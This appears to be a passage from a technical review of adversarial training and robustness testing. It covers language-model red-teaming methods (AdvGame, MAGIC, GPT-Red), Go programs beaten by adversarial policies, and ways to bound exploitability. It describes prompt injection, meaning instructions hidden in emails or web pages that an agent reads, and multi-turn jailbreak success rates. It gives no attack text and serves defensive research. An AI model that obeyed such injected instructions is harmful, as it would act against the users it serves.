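The original model's results differ by up to 18 points between the studies, so we can't tell from the table whether AdvGame or MAGIC is better. Against readable attacks, AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam, while MAGIC beat Self-RedTeam by only 4 to 7 points. Each comparison comes from the team that built the newer method.

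AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam disappears against GCG, as one would expect if the KL penalty kept unreadable strings like GCG's out of training. But MAGIC also has a KL penalty and did well against GCG, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation.

In MAGIC's multi-turn test, at least one of ten attack strategies still worked for 85.4% of harmful requests against the model trained with MAGIC, compared with 94.9% for the original model and 89.9% for Self-RedTeam. An equilibrium of a game with one prompt and one response gives no guarantee about longer conversations.

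The extra safety sometimes came with more refusals. AdvGame's version of Llama 3.1 answered 69.9% of disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8%, while its version of Qwen still answered 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the Llama adversary was too weak to produce enough convincing harmless examples.

### GPT-Red and much larger training runs

OpenAI used far more computing power to train *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), about as much as it used for the reinforcement learning of one of its recent main models. GPT-Red is an adversary that specializes in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It can change only a limited part of that material, but it can test attacks on the learner and revise them before submitting one.

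The game is usually not zero-sum, because the adversary earns reward for a valid attack that succeeds, while the learners earn reward for finishing their original task. Wallace and colleagues don't claim to reach an equilibrium, so their evidence for stability comes from training curves and from matches between players from different stages of training.

In smaller controlled runs, the adversary's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the learner adapted. Later adversaries were better against nearly all versions of the learner, which suggests steady progress rather than cycling. Learners trained this way were more robust on held-out tests than learners trained against frozen adversaries, including frozen ones that could test and revise their attacks.

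With only one learner to attack, the adversary often settled on a narrow range of strategies, so the researchers trained it against many learners, the reverse of training one robot against several adversaries. In one run with nine frozen learners, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the adversary had learned to look for each learner's weaknesses.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its GPT-5.6 model. For one test, the researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out one dataset from each area and left out coding agents entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.

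In another held-out exercise, GPT-Red could query each model and revise its attacks, and it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people for a 2025 competition. Those people were attacking earlier models, so they could not adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

On one class of direct attacks, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The two models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that exposure. The controlled runs are better evidence that a learning adversary helps. The figure of less than 4% measures protection against the adversary that helped train the model, and a different adversary might find attacks that GPT-Red never tried.

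## Testing a trained system and wording the claim

An adversary that took part in training, such as GPT-Red, is a poor test of the finished learner, because the learner has already adapted to it. Testers therefore train new adversaries after the learner has stopped changing.

### Attacking a frozen learner

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the learner in the form that people will use.
2. Decide what the adversary may do, what it can observe and how much computing power it gets.
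3. Train new adversaries against the frozen learner, from several starting points and with several budgets.
4. Pick the adversary that holds the learner to the lowest average payoff, and measure that payoff again in new episodes.
5. Report the payoff together with the budget.

Step 4 needs new episodes because the lowest of many noisy averages is low partly by chance. If 20 adversaries were equally strong, the lowest measured average would typically be about 1.9 standard errors below the true average.

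Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a frozen opponent behaves like part of the environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a best response to it. *NashPG* (2025) does this in large games, training a new adversary from scratch against each saved version of the learner.

Let $\hat\nu$ be the strongest adversary that the testers find. A perfect adversary does at least as much damage, so

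$$v-J(\mu,\hat\nu)\ \le\ v-\min_\nu J(\mu,\nu).$$

The right-hand side is the learner's exploitability, so the test gives only a lower bound on it. The true worst-case payoff may be lower than the one the testers found, but not higher. In large games the value $v$ is often unknown, so the payoff the testers found is the only figure to report.

Timbers and colleagues checked how tight the bound is in two small games where they could compute the exact answer. Their neural-network adversaries found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. In a larger poker game, they compared a learned adversary with local best response, a poker program that looks a short way ahead and then relies on a rule of thumb. Against a player that always calls, the learned adversary found 69% of the exploitability and local best response found 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned adversary found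 99% and local best response found 65%. Testers should therefore try different kinds of adversary and use the highest exploitability that any of them finds.

In chess, the learned adversary beat an early version of a program but found no way to exploit later ones. Timbers and colleagues think it failed because it never won a game and so had no wins to learn from. The final program still couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at its stronger settings, so better opponents existed and the adversary's training had failed to produce one. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the same method has succeeded against a comparable learner.

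### Exact worst cases in small games

If a game is small enough, a computer can find the perfect adversary by working through the game tree, in which every branch is a possible move or chance event. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual method. The program first calculates each state's reach probability, which is how likely the learner and chance are to produce that state. Where play ends, it groups the states that the adversary can't tell apart, multiplies each state's payoff by its reach probability and adds the results within each group. It then works back to the start, keeping the best option where the adversary moves and adding the branches' values where the learner or chance moves.

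A robot that guards left 52% of the time in the foot-guarding game averages $0.52\times3=1.56$ metres when pushed left and $0.48\times1=0.48$ metres when pushed right. The adversary therefore pushes right, and the robot's exploitability is the minimax value minus this result, or $0.75-0.48=0.27$ metres. The program that calculates this must average over the hidden states before it picks the adversary's move. If it picked a separate push for each foot the robot might be guarding, the adversary would always push the other foot, and the program would wrongly report a worst case of zero.

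To apply this method to a neural network, Holeček and Lisý query the network in every situation that a player can distinguish and record its action probabilities. They then compute the best response in the real game, even if the network trained on a learned model of it.

Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about $9\times10^{17}$ states, so visiting them all at three billion states per second would take ten years. Johanson and colleagues reduced the work by following only the public events and reusing the opponent's probabilities for all of a player's possible private hands (up to 1,326). With this and other speedups, they measured more than three dozen poker strategies using a total of ten years of processor time. Rudolph and colleagues later made exact calculations practical on ordinary computers for their five games, but *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*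 (2026) reports that a nine-cell board was the largest version of hidden-move Hex for which an exact calculation was practical.

Exact calculation is better wherever it is feasible. In Leduc poker, it took Timbers and colleagues 30 microseconds, while their learned adversary took 150 seconds and gave only a bound. A walking robot's positions and the pushes on it vary continuously, so testers cannot list them all and have to rely on trained adversaries.

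### The policy in training and the policy in use

Many learners sample their actions during training but always take the most likely action once deployed. These are different strategies, and their worst cases can differ greatly.

In matching pennies, where the learner wants the coins to match, suppose training ends with a learner that plays heads 50.1% of the time. An adversary that always plays tails holds it to an average of −0.002, so the random policy is almost optimal. But if the deployed learner always takes its most likely action, heads, it loses 1 every time to the same adversary. Similarly, the minimax solution of the foot-guarding game guards right more often than left. If the deployed robot always guards right, an adversary that pushes left holds it to 0 metres instead of 0.75.

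Partly removing the randomness also does harm. Developers often run language models at a sampling temperature below 1, which makes likely outputs even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. At that temperature, the foot-guarding robot would guard left 10% of the time instead of 25%, and its worst case would fall to 0.3 metres.

Removing randomness can help when the randomness was only an aid to training. In the game with a safe plan and a fast plan, the learner whose noise lowered its worst case to −1.4 would return to a worst case of −1 if it always took its most likely action. Since removing randomness can help or hurt, testers have to attack the version that people will use, with the same sampling settings and saved weights.

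### Adversaries at several temperatures

Testing at only one adversary temperature can hide a weakness. The table gives the average distance walked by two robots in the foot-guarding game:

| Adversary's temperature | Robot that guards left 52% of the time | Minimax robot |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1.02 m | 0.75 m |
| 1 | 0.75 m | 0.75 m |
| 0.3 | 0.51 m | 0.75 m |
| zero (perfect) | 0.48 m | 0.75 m |

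At temperature 1 the two robots look equally good, although one has a much worse guarantee.

A range of temperatures also helps testers check the adversaries. Let $D$ be the average damage an adversary does and $H$ its entropy. Suppose a warm adversary has found the best strategy for temperature $\tau_1$ and a cold one has found the best strategy for a lower temperature $\tau_2$. Neither would gain by switching to the other's strategy, so

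$$D_1+\tau_1H_1\ge D_2+\tau_1H_2,\qquad D_2+\tau_2H_2\ge D_1+\tau_2H_1.$$

Adding these gives $H_1\ge H_2$, and the second inequality then gives $D_2\ge D_1$. So in a zero-sum game, the colder adversary always does at least as much damage as the warmer one if both have trained successfully. If testers find that the warmer adversary does more damage, by more than the noise, the colder one has not finished learning. They can restart it from the warmer one's weights.

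When the game isn't zero-sum, a moderately error-prone attacker can do more damage than a perfectly rational one, so testers should report results for the whole range of attacker rationality they tested.

A paper should report tests with changed friction, mass or sensor noise separately. These changes are not chosen to hurt the particular learner being tested, so good scores on them, such as QARL's, do not establish an upper bound on exploitability.

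### Go programs that lose to weak players

Go is a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of these studies, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained adversaries against it. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and it could win only by playing legal moves. Each adversary trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved, which avoided the problem Timbers and colleagues had in chess.

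The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early, while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. They then stopped KataGo from passing its turn while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, which researchers call a cyclic attack. It also worked against KataGo without the repair:

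| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs. Its strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

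If the players take each colour equally often, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half its games on average. A program that loses 97% of its games therefore has an exploitability of about 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Exploitability alone isn't very informative, because in a game without hidden information, a deterministic program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. The compute needed to find the exploit is more informative. The cyclic adversary used 14% of KataGo's training compute, far less than it should take to beat a program of that strength by playing better Go.

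KataGo's developers responded by adding cyclic positions to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it recovered. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Newly trained or further-trained adversaries beat them all:

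| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, adversary with a different start | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
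| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Training for the adversary that found this attack started from an early version of the cyclic adversary, which is a reason to use several starting points. KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that an adversary with one working attack is under little pressure to find others.

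The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, the December 2023 network lost only 27% of games to the same cyclic adversary with 65,536 visits instead of 4,096. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

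*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker found a different weak point.

These results are strong evidence against treating success in self-play as a sign of equilibrium. Idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but two copies of the same program tend to visit the same positions and share weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is why so many Go programs have the cyclic weakness. KataGo did not use the regularized methods that provably approach equilibrium in small games, so the experiments don't show whether those methods would have prevented the cyclic weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying the method behind DeepNash.

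### Learning after the test

A test of a frozen learner says little about a learner that keeps training. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, limit the damage for methods that keep pulling the players towards their tested strategies. Let $\varepsilon$ be the tested exploitability, added over both players, $\tau$ the strength of the pull and $\|A\|_\infty$ the largest payoff. If the players then solve the regularized game exactly, their total exploitability is at most

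$$\varepsilon+\|A\|_\infty\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\tau}}.$$

In the proof, staying at the tested strategies incurs no penalty. The two players together could gain at most $\varepsilon$ by leaving, so the KL divergences from the tested strategies add up to at most $\varepsilon/\tau$. A standard inequality then bounds how far the probabilities can move, and multiplying that bound by the largest payoff gives the square-root term.

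The bound is 0.46 when payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the tested exploitability is 0.01, and the strength is 0.2, the value Kubicek and colleagues used. So a learner that was nearly unexploitable in the test could become far more exploitable without violating the theorem. The tested exploitability enters the bound under a square root, so reducing it a hundredfold reduces that term only tenfold.

The bound also holds only if learning covers the whole game, but a program often improves its play only from the current situation onwards and assumes that its opponent has followed the expected strategy so far. Kubicek and colleagues illustrate the danger with a version of matching pennies where the learner gets 1 if both players choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. The minimax solution is to play heads two thirds of the time, which guarantees 0.67 on average.

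Suppose the learner starts there but believes that its opponent, who has already chosen, plays heads 70% of the time, which makes heads look slightly better than tails. With a pull of strength 0.2 towards its starting strategy (the magnet), the learner moves to playing heads 77% of the time, and an opponent who switches to tails reduces its expected payoff to 0.47. If the learner keeps moving the magnet to its latest strategy, it ends up always playing heads, and the same opponent reduces its payoff to 0.

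A safer method lets the opponent reconsider its earlier choices while the learner improves its strategy. If the learner solves the resulting game exactly, it can't become more exploitable. Kubicek and colleagues' neural version only approximates that solution. It improved weak policies in small games but seemed to make the strongest ones slightly more exploitable in two of the three games.

They also reset the network after every playthrough, because early experiments suggested that what it learned in one situation made it play worse in others. A developer who keeps such updates has a new system and needs to repeat the tests.

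### Guarantees built into the controller

Some guarantees hold whatever the network learns, because another part of the controller enforces them. In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) assume a limit on the disturbances and use a measure of how far the system is from its target. They calculate which actions make that measure shrink fast enough even under the worst allowed disturbance. If the network proposes any other action, the controller replaces it with the nearest of these.

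Suppose a single number $x$ changes at the rate $x+u+w$, where $u$ is the controller's action and the disturbance $w$ is never larger than half of $x$. To make $x^2$ shrink at a relative rate of at least 1, the controller needs

$$2x(x+u+w)\le -x^2.$$

When $x$ is positive, the worst disturbance is $w=x/2$, so the condition becomes $u\le-2x$. At $x=1$, the controller changes a proposed action of −1.2 to −2 but leaves −3 unchanged. Whatever the network outputs, the distance from zero halves at least once every 1.4 units of time.

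This protection applies both during and after training, so further learning can't remove it. However, it guarantees stability but not a high reward, and depends on the assumed limit on disturbances and on the model of the system. The method also needs a set of safe actions that a program can compute.

More recent work on AI agents applies a similar principle without the control theory. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the defences most resistant to an adaptive attacker restrict where an agent's tool inputs may come from, instead of trying to detect malicious text. A built-in guarantee still covers only what its designers modelled. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, warns that an attacker needs only one route that the defence leaves open.

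### Two ways to word a result

Suppose a team has trained a simulated walking robot against an adversary whose temperature fell to 0.001, and the robot's score has stopped changing. This claim would be too strong:

> Adversarial training has brought the robot to its minimax solution, so no attack can make it fall.

A steady score against the training adversary doesn't establish a minimax solution, and even a minimax solution would guarantee only an average payoff against the attacks in the model. If the team then carried out the tests described above, it could support a claim like this one, in which the figures are invented:

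In simulation, the strongest of 40 new adversaries held the robot to an average of 31 metres, compared with 38 metres without an adversary. The adversaries could push either foot with up to 10 newtons. They started from eight different sets of weights, trained at temperatures of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, and each used up to twice the robot's own training steps. The robot always took its most likely action, and its weights stayed fixed. The 31-metre average comes from 1,000 episodes not used to choose the adversary. It is an estimate of the most the robot could guarantee against these pushes, and a better adversary might lower the average.
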